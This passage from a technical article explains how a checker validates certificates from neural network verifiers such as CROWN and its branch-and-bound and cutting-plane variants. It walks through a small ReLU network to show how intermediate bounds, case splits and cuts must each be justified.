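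This decomposition loses information because the numerator also occurs in the denominator. Take two positions with $s_1 \in [0, 1]$ and $s_2 = 0$. The true weight of the first lies between 0.5 and 0.731, but dividing the interval for $e^{s_1}$ by the interval for the sum gives 0.269 to 1.359, even though no weight can exceed 1. Writing the weight as $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$ recovers the true range. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) instead bounds the softmax as a single function and gives CROWN one lower and one upper linear bound for each weight. A checker needs a separately proved test for these bounds, whereas the rewritten formula needs only the tests for the exponential and the reciprocal.

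A full backward pass through attention is slow because every output position depends on all input positions, so Shi and colleagues work forwards within these layers. They bound each query, key and value below and above by linear functions of the inputs, then carry these bounds through the products and the softmax. The same rule about signs decides whether to use the lower or the upper function. A witness for this part is a set of linear functions of the inputs, which the checker compares with its own by bounding the difference over the input box.

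### Why local tests are enough

The soundness theorem behind all of this is short. Suppose that for every input in the box, each pre-activation lies in its stated interval, and suppose that every line passes its local test on that interval. Then, at each stage of the backward pass,

$$c^{\top}a^n \ge g^{\top}a^k + d$$

holds for the values that the network really computes from any input $x$ in the box. In particular, the final minimum is a valid lower bound.

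The proof is by induction over the layers, from the output to the input. Fix any $x$ in the box and let the $a$'s and $z$'s be their true values at $x$. At the start both sides are equal. Suppose the inequality holds after layer $k$. Since $z_i$ lies in $[l_i, u_i]$, both of its lines are valid at this value. If $g_i \ge 0$, then $g_i a_i \ge g_i(p_i z_i + q_i)$, and if $g_i < 0$, then $g_i a_i \ge g_i(P_i z_i + Q_i)$. Summing over the neurons shows that the inequality still holds after the first step. The second step replaces $z^k$ with $W^k a^{k-1} + b^k$, which is equal to it. At the input, replacing a linear function with its minimum over the box cannot increase the right-hand side. When the verifier exports the coefficients, the constants $e$ replace the intercepts and the rest of the proof is the same.

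The argument doesn't depend on how the verifier found its lines, and it treats each neuron separately, so supporting a new activation function only requires proving a new local test. Singh and colleagues automate such proofs with a tool called ProveSound. It takes a verifier's rules, written in a small special-purpose language, and the inequality that the backward pass should preserve, then uses a logic solver to check whether each rule preserves it. The result covers networks of any architecture, because ProveSound uses a symbolic network that stands for every part of a network where a rule could apply. ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, so it would miss bugs in the program that implements them.

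For witnesses that consist of linear functions of the inputs, the induction runs forwards instead. A node's bounds are valid if the bounds of all nodes that feed into it are valid and the step from them to the node is sound. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states this as a theorem in Lean. It leaves the rule for each step abstract so that plain CROWN and its variants can share one proof. Each rule then needs a separate proof that it is sound. For exp, tanh and similar functions, the framework explicitly assumes that the rule is sound.

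The theorem guarantees enclosure only at nodes for which the witness contains a bound. A witness that omits the output node can therefore satisfy every condition without bounding the output, so the checker must also confirm that the witness contains a bound for that node.

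## The intermediate neuron bounds on which a linear bound depends

Backward substitution gives a valid bound only if every pre-activation lies in its stated interval. For example, a ReLU's upper line can fall below the ReLU outside the interval for which the verifier chose it. These intervals come from earlier computations. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how α-CROWN uses the bounds for one layer to obtain the pre-activation intervals of the next, whose lines need to hold only on those intervals. A checker therefore has to justify the intermediate intervals as well as the final bound.

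### How one interval changes the example

The worked example took $z_3 \in [-1, \tfrac53]$ as given. The lower end follows from $a_1 \ge 0$ and $a_2 \ge 0$. The upper end is itself a linear bound:

$$z_3 = a_1 + a_2 - 1 \;\le\; \tfrac23(z_1 + 1) + \tfrac13(z_2 + 2) - 1 \;=\; x_1 + \tfrac13 x_2 + \tfrac13 \;\le\; \tfrac53.$$

This proof uses the intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$, which come directly from the input box, so the chain ends there.

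Now let $u$ be whatever upper limit the checker uses for $z_3$, with the lower limit fixed at $-1$. The upper line of the third ReLU is $a_3 \le \frac{u}{u+1}(z_3 + 1)$. Continuing to the inputs as before replaces $z_3 + 1$ with at most $\tfrac83$, so the final bound is

$$a_3 \le \frac{8u}{3(u + 1)}.$$

| Upper limit for $z_3$ | Where it comes from | Bound on $a_3$ | Claim $a_3 < \tfrac74$ |
|---|---|---|---|
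| $5/3$ | Linear bound | $5/3$ | Proved |
| $2$ | Interval propagation | $16/9$ | Not proved |
| $1/2$ | A bug in the verifier | $8/9$ (false) | Accepted for a false reason |

With the interval from interval propagation, the upper bound is $\tfrac{16}{9}$, which is $\tfrac{1}{36}$ too large to prove the property. Better multipliers would not lower this bound, because it is the exact maximum of the linear program that uses this interval.

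The last row is more serious because a checker that trusts the exported interval would accept a witness for a false bound, $a_3 \le \tfrac89$. At the input $(1, 0)$ the network computes $z_1 = z_2 = 1$, so $z_3 = 1$ and $a_3 = 1$. The checker's other tests would all pass, since the line $\tfrac13(z_3 + 1)$ meets the ReLU at both ends of $[-1, \tfrac12]$ and the arithmetic of the backward pass is correct. At $z_3 = 1$ the line is at $\tfrac23$, below the ReLU, but the checker would not test that point because it lies outside the false interval.

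*Certified but Private* (2026), which proves CROWN bounds cryptographically without revealing the network, tests ReLU lines in a similar way. It checks that the upper line meets the ReLU at $l$ and $u$, and that the lower line has an allowed slope. These checks establish that the lines bound the ReLU on $[l, u]$, but a separate proof is needed to show that the pre-activation stays inside that interval.

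An upper limit of 0 for $z_3$ would be even worse, because the checker would treat the neuron as inactive and conclude that $a_3 = 0$. An exact encoding of the ReLU with a switch variable $s$ has the same problem. With $u = \tfrac12$, its inequality $a \le su$ forces $a_3 \le \tfrac12$ for either value of $s$. Gokavarapu proves the encoding exact only for bounds that are valid on the region in question.

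Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced this kind of error into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. They shrank the intermediate bounds towards the values that the network computes at the centre of the input region, and measured how much shrinking it took before the verifiers wrongly reported an instance with a known counterexample as verified.

### Where the checker can get its intervals

A checker can accept the exported intervals, compute its own, or demand a proof of each one.

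| Source of the intervals | Tightness | Extra data in the witness | Verifier in the trusted base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported and accepted as they are | Same as the verifier's | Two numbers per neuron | Yes |
| Interval propagation | Often very loose | None | No |
| Backward passes with one shared set of slopes | Usually in between | One slope per unstable neuron | No |
| A separate witness for each bound | Same as the verifier's | Up to one number per earlier neuron, for each bound | No |

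Accepting the intervals as given can still be useful as a partial check. TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* lets a certificate declare a neuron active or inactive, and tests the declaration against the neuron's interval. The theorem for this function assumes that the intervals are correct, so its result holds only if their correctness is established separately.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can establish the intermediate bounds with no exported data. TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect* proves that if every node's interval follows the propagation rule, the intervals enclose all the true values. The theorem covers a limited set of operations and assumes real arithmetic. IBP's bounds are loose, and they get looser with depth.

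*TorchLean* compares methods on 30 instances with fully connected digit classifiers. Interval propagation alone proved none of them, CROWN in Lean proved 6 with or without α slopes, and an external α-CROWN run proved 13. The TorchLean certificates for α,β-CROWN contain pre-activation intervals from interval propagation. This may explain why adding slopes didn't help, although the paper doesn't give a reason for the gap.

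The checker can get tighter intervals by running a backward pass from each hidden neuron. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the name CROWN-IBP when the intervals come from interval propagation, and CROWN when they come from running CROWN on each earlier layer in turn. A checker can run CROWN on each earlier layer with the slopes exported for the final bound, or with CROWN's standard rule, which needs no exported slopes. Both options are sound, but they require a backward pass for each neuron instead of one for the whole network.

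Slopes that suit one bound can be poor for another. In the example, the upper bound on $z_3$ uses only upper lines, so the checker obtains $\tfrac53$ without any slopes. The lower bound is

$$z_3 \ge \alpha_1 z_1 + \alpha_2 z_2 - 1 = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2 - 1.$$

CROWN's standard rule sets $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, which gives $z_3 \ge -2$. Interval propagation gives the tighter bound $z_3 \ge -1$. Since both methods give valid bounds, a checker should compute both and keep the tighter limit at each end, here $[-1, \tfrac53]$.

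With a separate witness for each bound, a checker can reproduce every bound the verifier found. Each witness can be a set of slopes, a set of exported coefficients, or a dual solution of a linear program. These witnesses take considerable storage in a deep network, because every neuron in a late layer needs numbers for all the layers before it.

These methods combine well. In the first layer, interval propagation is exact because each pre-activation is a linear function of inputs that vary independently. For later layers, the checker can start with intervals and run backward passes only from neurons that remain unstable. The verifier exports individual slopes for the few bounds that the shared slopes leave too loose. LeCates and Wu's Luna similarly skips the backward pass for the first layer and for any layer in which every neuron is stable.

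### The order of checking

The checker must work through the intervals from the input towards the output, although each backward pass runs the other way. To bound $z_3$, it needs proved intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$, and to bound $a_3$, it also needs one for $z_3$. The verifier normally computes the intervals in the same order. For example, the α-CROWN pseudocode in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) starts from interval bounds for all layers, then goes through the layers one by one and substitutes backwards from each.

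A checker that confirms each step but ignores the order can accept nonsense. Consider a witness with two entries:

1. $z_3 \le \tfrac12$, because $z_3 \le a_3$ and entry 2 bounds $a_3$.
2. $a_3 \le \tfrac12$, because $a_3 = \max(0, z_3)$ and entry 1 bounds $z_3$.

Each conclusion follows from the other, but both are false at $(1, 0)$, where $z_3 = a_3 = 1$. The same argument would "prove" any other non-negative limit.

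Circular dependence is impossible if the entries are numbered and each one uses only entries with smaller numbers. The first entry must then follow from the network and the input box alone, and the rest are justified by induction. TorchLean's theorem on interval certificates explicitly assumes that every node has a smaller number than the nodes it feeds into. The checker should test the numbering itself instead of relying on the order in which the verifier wrote the file.

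In ordinary backward substitution, proofs can't be circular as long as each refers only to earlier layers. In verifiers based on linear programming, information about a late layer can also tighten the bounds on an early one, because a linear program can contain the whole network. Suppose the verifier uses the old interval for $z_3$ to tighten $z_1$, then uses the new interval for $z_1$ to tighten $z_3$. This is sound, but if the file keeps only the latest interval for each neuron, the proof for $z_1$ appears to use the new interval for $z_3$, and the two proofs depend on each other.

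The witness must therefore keep the old interval for $z_3$ as a separate entry, at least until no proof depends on it. Marabou's proofs have a suitable structure. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), each bound-tightening lemma in these proofs starts from a ground bound and yields a learned bound that replaces an existing one.

Some bounds also depend on the assumption that the property fails. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, define a lemma as a set of constraints that must hold for every input in the box whose output is unsafe. The constraints may be false for safe inputs. In the example, a counterexample would need $a_3 \ge \tfrac74$ and hence $z_3 \ge \tfrac74$. This contradicts $z_3 \le \tfrac53$, which proves the claim. Exporting $z_3 \ge \tfrac74$ as an interval bound for the whole box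 would be wrong, because $z_3$ can be as low as $-1$ there. The checker therefore has to keep the assumption with every bound derived from it.

### What joint optimisation requires a verifier to export

In its simplest form, α-CROWN computes the intermediate intervals once and then optimises only the slopes for the final bound. This is the default in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*. If the intervals come from a CROWN pass with standard slopes, the checker can repeat that pass, so the witness needs only the optimised slopes.

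Joint optimisation also adjusts the slopes used to compute the intermediate intervals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN* that with fixed intervals, the best slopes and multipliers can only match the optimum of the linear program. Also tightening the intervals shrinks the triangles, so the result can beat that optimum. In the example, replacing the interval bound $z_3 \le 2$ with $z_3 \le \tfrac53$ improves the optimum from $\tfrac{16}{9}$ to $\tfrac53$.

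The slopes behind different bounds are independent variables. For each neuron in layer $i$ there is one set for its lower bound and another for its upper bound, and each set has a slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. With $L$ hidden layers of $d$ unstable neurons each, this comes to

$$2d \cdot d\,(0 + 1 + \cdots + (L - 1)) = L(L - 1)\,d^2$$

slopes for the intermediate bounds. For six layers of 256 neurons, that is 1,966,080 slopes, six times the number of weights between the hidden layers. Wang and colleagues found the full set too large to optimise efficiently, so they let all neurons in a layer share the same slopes. In the six-layer network this leaves 7,680. The witness shrinks by the same factor of 256. auto_LiRPA offers sharing as an option that saves memory on very large models and makes the bounds slightly looser.

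Luna stores each set of slopes under two labels, the neuron's layer and the layer where the backward pass started, to distinguish it from the others. A witness can use the same labels. Proving both output bounds requires the slopes from both of Luna's optimisation runs, including those used to compute the intermediate intervals.

The best bounds may also come from different iterations. Luna optimises only the output bound, so a step that improves it may loosen an intermediate interval. To prevent this, Luna keeps the best lower and upper limits so far for each neuron. Suppose one iteration uses $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0$ and obtains $z_3 \ge -1$, and a later one changes $\alpha_1$ to 1 and obtains only $z_3 \ge -2$. Luna would keep the limit $-1$, but the final slopes no longer prove it. If the verifier exported those slopes with the interval $[-1, \tfrac53]$, the checker would have to reject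 the lower limit, although it is true.

The verifier should therefore save the slopes for a bound whenever it saves the bound. By default, auto_LiRPA saves the slopes and bounds of the best iteration together. A verifier like Luna, which keeps the best limit for each neuron separately, must also save the slopes for each limit separately.

Even the right slopes may fail to reproduce a saved bound if the earlier intervals have become tighter in the meantime. This is surprising, but the example contains such a case. With the true interval $z_3 \in [-1, 1]$, backward substitution gave $a_3 \le \tfrac43$. The looser interval $[-2, 1]$ has a flatter upper line, $\tfrac13(z_3 + 2)$, and the result is

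$$a_3 \le \tfrac13\left(\tfrac53 + 2\right) = \tfrac{11}{9},$$

which is tighter. Substitution replaces $z_3$ with a linear bound that reaches $\tfrac53$, beyond the interval's upper end, and there the flatter line is lower.

The verifier could save the old intervals along with the slopes, but exporting the slopes of the upper lines too is simpler. For a fixed slope, the smallest valid intercept never increases as the interval shrinks. With slope $\tfrac13$ on the interval $[-1, 1]$, the intercept is $\tfrac23$, and the bound is again $\tfrac{11}{9}$. The checker can then use the best intervals it has proved so far, and each saved bound is at least as tight as before. Exporting the coefficients at every layer has the same effect, because the checker takes each constant from the worst case over the interval.

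Alternatively, the verifier can run the checker's computation once when the optimisation ends and export the resulting intervals. Some will be looser than the best ones the verifier found, but this doesn't matter if the property still follows from them.

Intermediate bounds from stronger methods are harder to export. For some small fully connected classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing some of the intermediate bounds by mixed integer programming, which splits neurons into cases. A single set of slopes generally can't prove such a bound. Either the proof has to cover all the cases, or the verifier has to replace the bound with a looser one that one backward pass can justify.

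### Dropping and loosening bounds

For a stable neuron, the checker needs a proof of only one bound's sign. If $l \ge 0$, it replaces the ReLU with $a = z$ and does not need the upper bound. If $u \le 0$, it uses $a = 0$ and does not need the lower bound. TorchLean's *Verification* states the same rule for neurons that a certificate declares active or inactive. The bound's exact value is not needed either, so a verifier that has proved $z \ge 0.37$ can export a rougher proof of $z \ge 0$.

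Luna keeps the bounds from interval propagation for stable neurons. This is right because the replacement for a stable neuron's ReLU depends only on the sign of its input, which interval propagation already proves. LeCates and Wu instead justify it by arguing that these bounds are already as tight as CROWN's, which is not true in general. For example, both methods prove that $z_3 + 2$ is always positive, but interval propagation gives it an upper bound of 4, while the linear bound gives $\tfrac{11}{3}$.

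The checker does need both bounds of a stable neuron in two cases: when a backward pass stops at the neuron and substitutes an endpoint of its interval, and when the checker corrects for residuals left by rounded coefficients. Interval propagation usually suffices in the second case, because even a loose bound contributes little when the residual is tiny.

Unstable neurons can sometimes do without an interval as well. Since lower lines $\alpha z$ don't depend on it, an interval matters only where some pass uses the upper line. The bound

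$$a_1 - a_2 \le \tfrac23(z_1 + 1) - \alpha z_2$$

depends on the interval for $z_1$ but not on the one for $z_2$. To find the bounds it must export, a verifier can start from the final pass, mark the limits that this pass uses, then mark the limits used in their proofs, and continue back to the inputs. It can leave out everything unmarked.

Limits that remain can often be coarser. The claim $a_3 < \tfrac74$ holds with $\tfrac1{12}$ to spare when $z_3 \le \tfrac53$, and solving

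$$\frac{8u}{3(u + 1)} < \frac74$$

shows that any valid upper limit below $\tfrac{21}{11} \approx 1.909$ is enough. The verifier can therefore export $z_3 \le \tfrac74$, which has a short binary form, unlike $\tfrac53$. The proof of this limit can use rougher numbers too. With coefficients $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac38$ for $z_1$ and $z_2$ instead of $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$, the constants for $a_1$ and $a_2$ are $\tfrac34$ each, and

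$$z_3 \le \tfrac58 z_1 + \tfrac38 z_2 + \tfrac12 = x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac12 \le \tfrac74.$$

The final pass then gives $a_3 \le \tfrac{56}{33} \approx 1.697$, which still proves the claim.

The lower limit of $z_3$ can be even looser. If the upper limit is exactly $\tfrac53$, reducing the lower limit from $-1$ to $-100$ leaves the final bound at $\tfrac53$, because every upper line passes through the point $(\tfrac53, \tfrac53)$, where the linear bound on $z_3$ reaches its maximum.

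When the verifier rounds a bound, it must round outwards, because the checker accepts an exported interval only if it contains the interval the checker derived. The checker then uses the exported numbers in all later steps, which keeps its fractions short. For example, an upper bound of 1.6667 for $z_3$ would pass, but 1.6666 would fail because the checker's derived upper bound is $\tfrac53$, even though $z_3$ never exceeds 1.

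In a deep network, one coarse intermediate bound can loosen many later ones, and the looseness may grow from layer to layer. Before exporting a witness, the verifier can coarsen or drop some intermediate bounds, run the checker's computation, and undo the change if the final bound no longer proves the property.

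## Witnesses for verifiers that split cases and add cuts

The triangle relaxations of the example network allow $a_3$ to reach $\tfrac53$, so no choice of multipliers can prove $a_3 < \tfrac54$, even though $a_3$ never exceeds 1. To prove this claim, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and treats the inputs with $z \le 0$ and those with $z \ge 0$ as separate cases, or it divides the input box in two. Each case has a tighter relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases and splits again wherever the bound is too weak. The cases form a tree, and the search ends when every leaf (a case that is not split further) has a bound that proves the property.

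Since $\tfrac54$ is positive, $a_3 < \tfrac54$ holds exactly when $z_3 < \tfrac54$, so it is enough to show that $a_1 + a_2 < \tfrac94$.

| Case | Upper bound on $a_1 + a_2$ | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | $\tfrac23(z_1 + 1) + \tfrac13(z_2 + 2)$ | $8/3$ | Split on $z_2$ |
| $z_2 \le 0$ | $\tfrac23(z_1 + 1)$ | $2$ | Proved |
| $z_2 \ge 0$ | $\tfrac23(z_1 + 1) + z_2$ | $7/3$ | Split on $z_1$ |
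| $z_2 \ge 0$, $z_1 \le 0$ | $z_2$ | $1$ | Proved |
| $z_2 \ge 0$, $z_1 \ge 0$ | $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$ | $2$ | Proved |

The checker must confirm that the three leaves together cover the whole box and that each leaf has a valid witness. It can ignore the bounds that were too weak and how the verifier chose these neurons.

The number of leaves varies greatly. Using the same verifier and splitting rule, Wang and colleagues report averages of 41 branches per property for one image classifier and 208,018 for another.

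### Testing that the leaves cover the problem

When a verifier splits on neurons, the witness should contain the tree of splits. At each inner node, the checker checks that one child adds $z \le 0$ and the other adds $z \ge 0$ for the same neuron. Every real number satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the two children cover their parent, and by induction the leaves cover the box.

Both children contain the boundary $z = 0$. This overlap is sound because the cases only have to cover every possibility, though Gokavarapu's rule for splits requires that they not overlap. If a verifier describes one side as $z < 0$, the checker can use $z \le 0$. The checker must reject a pair such as $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 10^{-6}$, because it leaves a gap. If a child is missing, the checker needs a proof that its case is empty.

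A list of leaves without the tree is harder to check. In general, deciding whether a list of sign patterns covers all combinations is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true. Leaves from a tree can be checked more easily by adding the fractions of sign patterns they cover. A leaf with $k$ splits covers a fraction $2^{-k}$, so the sum in the example is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1$. A sum of 1 proves coverage only if every two leaves require opposite signs for some neuron. The leaves $z_1 \le 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$ also give $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, but they omit the inputs for which both neurons are active.

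For input splits, each inner node names an input and a split point $m$, and its children divide that input's range $[l, u]$ into $[l, m]$ and $[m, u]$. The checker should build these boxes itself, starting from the box in the property file. Rounding $m$ is then harmless, because both children use the same number. If the verifier instead exports the boxes and rounds each one separately, it can leave gaps. For example, if it splits $x_1$ at $\tfrac13$ and writes $[-1, 0.3333]$ and $[0.3334, 1]$, no leaf covers the inputs in between. Outward rounding turns the gap into an overlap, but each leaf's witness must then hold for a slightly larger box.

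TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes a check for leaves that α,β-CROWN exports after splitting the input box. Lean confirms that each leaf lies inside the root box and that at least one of its exported lower bounds exceeds the corresponding threshold. One is enough because a counterexample would have to violate every threshold condition at once. According to the documentation, the solver is still trusted for the bounds. The listed tests don't check whether the leaves cover the root box, and the exporter computes that box from the leaves' smallest and largest coordinates.

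Two leaves at opposite corners can pass such tests. Suppose the claim is $a_2 < \tfrac34$ and the leaves are $[-1, 0] \times [0, \tfrac12]$ and $[0, 1] \times [\tfrac12, 1]$. The claim is true in both, since $a_2$ is at most 0 in the first and $\tfrac12$ in the second. Their smallest and largest coordinates together match those of the full input box, but neither leaf contains $(1, 0)$, where $a_2 = 1$.

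### The beta parameter

In the leaf $z_1 \le 0$, the first neuron is inactive, so $a_1 = 0$ and

$$a_1 + a_2 \le \tfrac13(z_2 + 2) = \tfrac13 x_1 - \tfrac13 x_2 + \tfrac23.$$

This has a maximum of 1 over the box, at the input $(1, 0)$. But that input has $z_1 = 1$, so it is outside the leaf. The calculation uses the split to simplify the ReLU but doesn't restrict the maximisation to inputs that satisfy it.

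The remedy is to give the split constraint its own multiplier, $\beta$. In this leaf $-\beta z_1$ is never negative if $\beta \ge 0$, so adding it to an upper bound is sound:

$$a_1 + a_2 \le \tfrac13(z_2 + 2) - \beta z_1 = \left(\tfrac13 - \beta\right)x_1 - \left(\tfrac13 + \beta\right)x_2 + \tfrac23.$$

The maximum over the box is $\tfrac23 + |\tfrac13 - \beta|$. With $\beta = 0$ the bound is 1, as before, and with $\beta = \tfrac13$ it falls to $\tfrac23$. With $\beta = 1$ it is $\tfrac43$, which is loose but still valid.

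β-CROWN gives each split neuron a non-negative multiplier $\beta$. In a backward pass for a lower bound, if the neuron's output has coefficient $g$, its pre-activation $z$ gets coefficient $g - \beta$ in the case $z \ge 0$ and $\beta$ in the case $z \le 0$. Setting every $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary CROWN. Wang and colleagues derive $\beta$ as the dual variable of the split constraint in the leaf's linear program, which explains why any non-negative value is valid. A witness needs at most one $\beta$ per split on the path to the leaf, and the verifier can round it freely. Leaves can share the slopes $\alpha$ if the resulting bounds are good enough.

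A witness that exports coefficients layer by layer doesn't need a separate $\beta$. The checker uses the leaf's interval, here $[-1, 0]$ for $z_1$, when it computes each constant. For the exported coefficient $-\tfrac13$, it evaluates $\max(0, z) + \tfrac13 z$ at $-1$ and $0$ and takes the larger value, $0$. This gives the same bound of $\tfrac23$. If rounding or a bug changed the coefficient to $\tfrac1{10}$, which corresponds to a negative $\beta$, the constant would rise to $\tfrac1{10}$ and the bound would remain valid.

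Some cases contain no inputs at all. If the verifier adds $z_3 \ge 0$ to the leaf $z_1 \le 0$, then $a_2$ would have to be at least 1, but it is at most $\tfrac23$. Let $\beta_3$ be the multiplier of the new constraint and set $\beta_1 = \tfrac13(1 + \beta_3)$. Then

$$a_3 = z_3 \le (1 + \beta_3)(a_2 - 1) - \beta_1 z_1 \le -\tfrac13(1 + \beta_3),$$

and increasing $\beta_3$ pushes the bound as low as we like. CROWN without $\beta$ can't detect every such case. The checker needs no special rule for empty leaves, since it can accept them on the strength of an ordinary bound.

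### Bounds for the whole box and bounds for one leaf

An intermediate bound that holds on the whole box also holds in every leaf. The three-leaf proof uses only the root intervals $z_1 \in [-1, 2]$ and $z_2 \in [-2, 1]$, together with the split constraints. A checker can verify such root bounds once and reuse them, so each leaf needs one backward pass.

Bounds that use a split constraint are tighter but hold only where the constraint does. In the leaf $z_1 \le 0$,

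$$z_2 \le z_2 - z_1 = -2x_2 \le 0,$$

so the second neuron is inactive too and $a_1 + a_2 = 0$. Using this bound elsewhere would be a mistake, because $z_2 = 1$ at $(1, 0)$.

Such bounds can make the tree smaller. In the case $z_2 \ge 0$, the same argument gives $z_1 \ge z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2 \ge 0$. Both neurons are therefore active and $a_1 + a_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$, so the second split is unnecessary. The verifier can export either three leaves with root bounds or two leaves and one additional bound.

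β-CROWN can also optimise the intermediate bounds inside each case. However, its formula for a neuron uses splits only from earlier layers, so it would miss both bounds above, where the two neurons share a layer. A linear program over the whole network would find them.

The checker can store each bound with the split constraints that its proof assumes, and let a leaf use the bound only if the leaf has all of those constraints. Every leaf below an inner node can then use the bounds proved at that node, so it makes sense to prove each bound as high in the tree as possible.

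Reusing root bounds is less attractive after input splits, because they remain valid but lose much of the benefit of the smaller box. On the half of the box with $x_2 \le \tfrac12$, the root intervals give a bound of $\tfrac52$ on $a_1 + a_2$. Recomputing the intervals gives $z_1 \in [-1, \tfrac32]$ and $z_2 \in [-\tfrac32, 1]$, which improves the bound to $\tfrac{23}{10}$.

### Why a cut needs its own proof

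A verifier can also strengthen a relaxation by adding cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that remove false behaviours from the relaxation while keeping every true one. In the example, $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ is a cut because it holds for the network, while the triangles allow the sum to reach $\tfrac83$. Using this cut with a multiplier of 1 gives the bound $z_3 \le 1$ without any splitting.

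*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends bound propagation to arbitrary cuts. Its method, GCP-CROWN, accepts inequalities that combine pre-activations, activations and switch variables from any layers. It gives each cut a non-negative multiplier and includes the cut's coefficients in the backward pass. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound for the relaxation with the cuts, so a checker can treat them as ordinary dual values.

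The cut needs its own proof, because GCP-CROWN's propagation works for any added inequality, true or false. If a bug replaced the cut with $a_1 + a_2 \le \tfrac32$, the same arithmetic would give $a_3 \le \tfrac12$, which is false at $(1, 0)$. Adding a cut that the original relaxation already implies would change nothing, so no combination of the existing rows can justify a useful cut. The witness must include a proof that uses the ReLU's two modes.

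Cuts on switch variables also make the backward pass more error-prone. Consider an unstable neuron whose two upper constraints, $a \le su$ and $a \le z - l(1 - s)$, get multipliers $\gamma$ and $\pi$ that add up to $G$. If the cuts contribute $q\,s$ to a lower bound, the best choice that removes $s$ is

$$\pi = \frac{uG - q}{u - l},$$

limited to the range from 0 to $G$. The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues prints $+q$ instead. With $l = -1$, $u = 2$, $G = 1$ and $q = -\tfrac12$, the printed formula gives $\pi = \tfrac12$ and a constant of $-\tfrac12$, but these multipliers justify only $-\tfrac32$. A later paper that shares one author with it, Huan Zhang, has the correct sign. A checker can avoid the formula altogether by reading $\gamma$ and $\pi$ from the witness and evaluating the terms in $s$ at 0 and 1.

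### Recording the derivation of a cut

Integer programming has a format for such proofs. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, introduced VIPR, which flattens a branch-and-bound tree into a list of statements. Each statement is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by one of three rules:

- A linear combination adds multiples of earlier inequalities, as a dual solution does.
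- Rounding uses the fact that a sum of whole-number variables with whole-number coefficients is itself whole. If such a sum is at least $\tfrac14$, it is at least 1.
- Unsplitting removes assumptions. If an inequality follows both from $s \le 0$ and from $s \ge 1$, and $s$ is a whole number, then it holds without either.

The cut $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ has a short derivation in this style. The given rows include the box, the layer equations and the exact encoding of the two ReLUs, which contains $a_1 \le 2s_1$, $a_1 \le z_1 + 1 - s_1$, $a_2 \le s_2$ and $a_2 \le z_2 + 2 - 2s_2$.

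| No. | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_2 \le 0$ | Assumption | 1 |
| 2 | $s_2 \ge 1$ | Assumption | 2 |
| 3 | $s_1 \le 0$ | Assumption | 3 |
| 4 | $s_1 \ge 1$ | Assumption | 4 |
| 5 | $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ | $a_1 \le 2s_1 \le 2$ and $a_2 \le s_2 \le 0$ | 1 |
| 6 | $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ | $a_1 \le 2s_1 \le 0$ and $a_2 \le s_2 \le 1$ | 3 |
| 7 | $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ | $a_1 \le z_1$, $a_2 \le z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$ | 2, 4 |
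| 8 | $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ | Unsplit 6 and 7 on 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 9 | $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ | Unsplit 5 and 8 on 1 and 2 | Nothing |

Statement 9 is a cut that any leaf can use. The checker is not given a tree, and it checks coverage by testing only that each unsplitting step uses two assumptions of the right form. VIPR files omit the last column to save space, so the checker computes which assumptions each statement depends on. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) makes these sets of assumptions explicit to remove a possible ambiguity.

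Cheung and colleagues added certificate output to an exact version of SCIP. On 39 easier integer programs that it solved within an hour, solving and writing the certificate took 48.0 seconds on average, and checking took 11.5 seconds. A separate program removes unneeded statements and reorders the rest, which reduced the average file size from 77 to 34 megabytes. In one extreme case, it reduced a file from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes because the bound at the root of the search tree already proved the result. Neural network verifiers could trim their search trees in the same way.

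A VIPR certificate proves a result only for the problem written in its file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that this may not be the problem the user meant. The risk is considerable for a network, because the given rows contain intermediate bounds, such as the 2 in $a_1 \le 2s_1$. The checker must generate these rows itself from the network and bounds it has already verified.

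### Cuts imported from an integer programming solver

Zhang and colleagues obtain their cuts from an off-the-shelf integer programming solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on CPUs while bound propagation explores branches on a GPU. With these cuts, their verifier solved every instance of one standard benchmark in under five seconds on average. On a harder benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool of the 2021 competition.

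The verifier receives the cuts as finished inequalities, without their derivations. Commercial solvers work in floating point, so a cut may be slightly wrong even if the method behind it is sound. An exact solver can supply the missing derivations. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) restricts its certificates to the elementary VIPR steps. SCIP 10 can write such derivations for Gomory cuts, a classical family. Each derivation combines existing rows, then uses unsplitting to justify the rounding that produces the cut.

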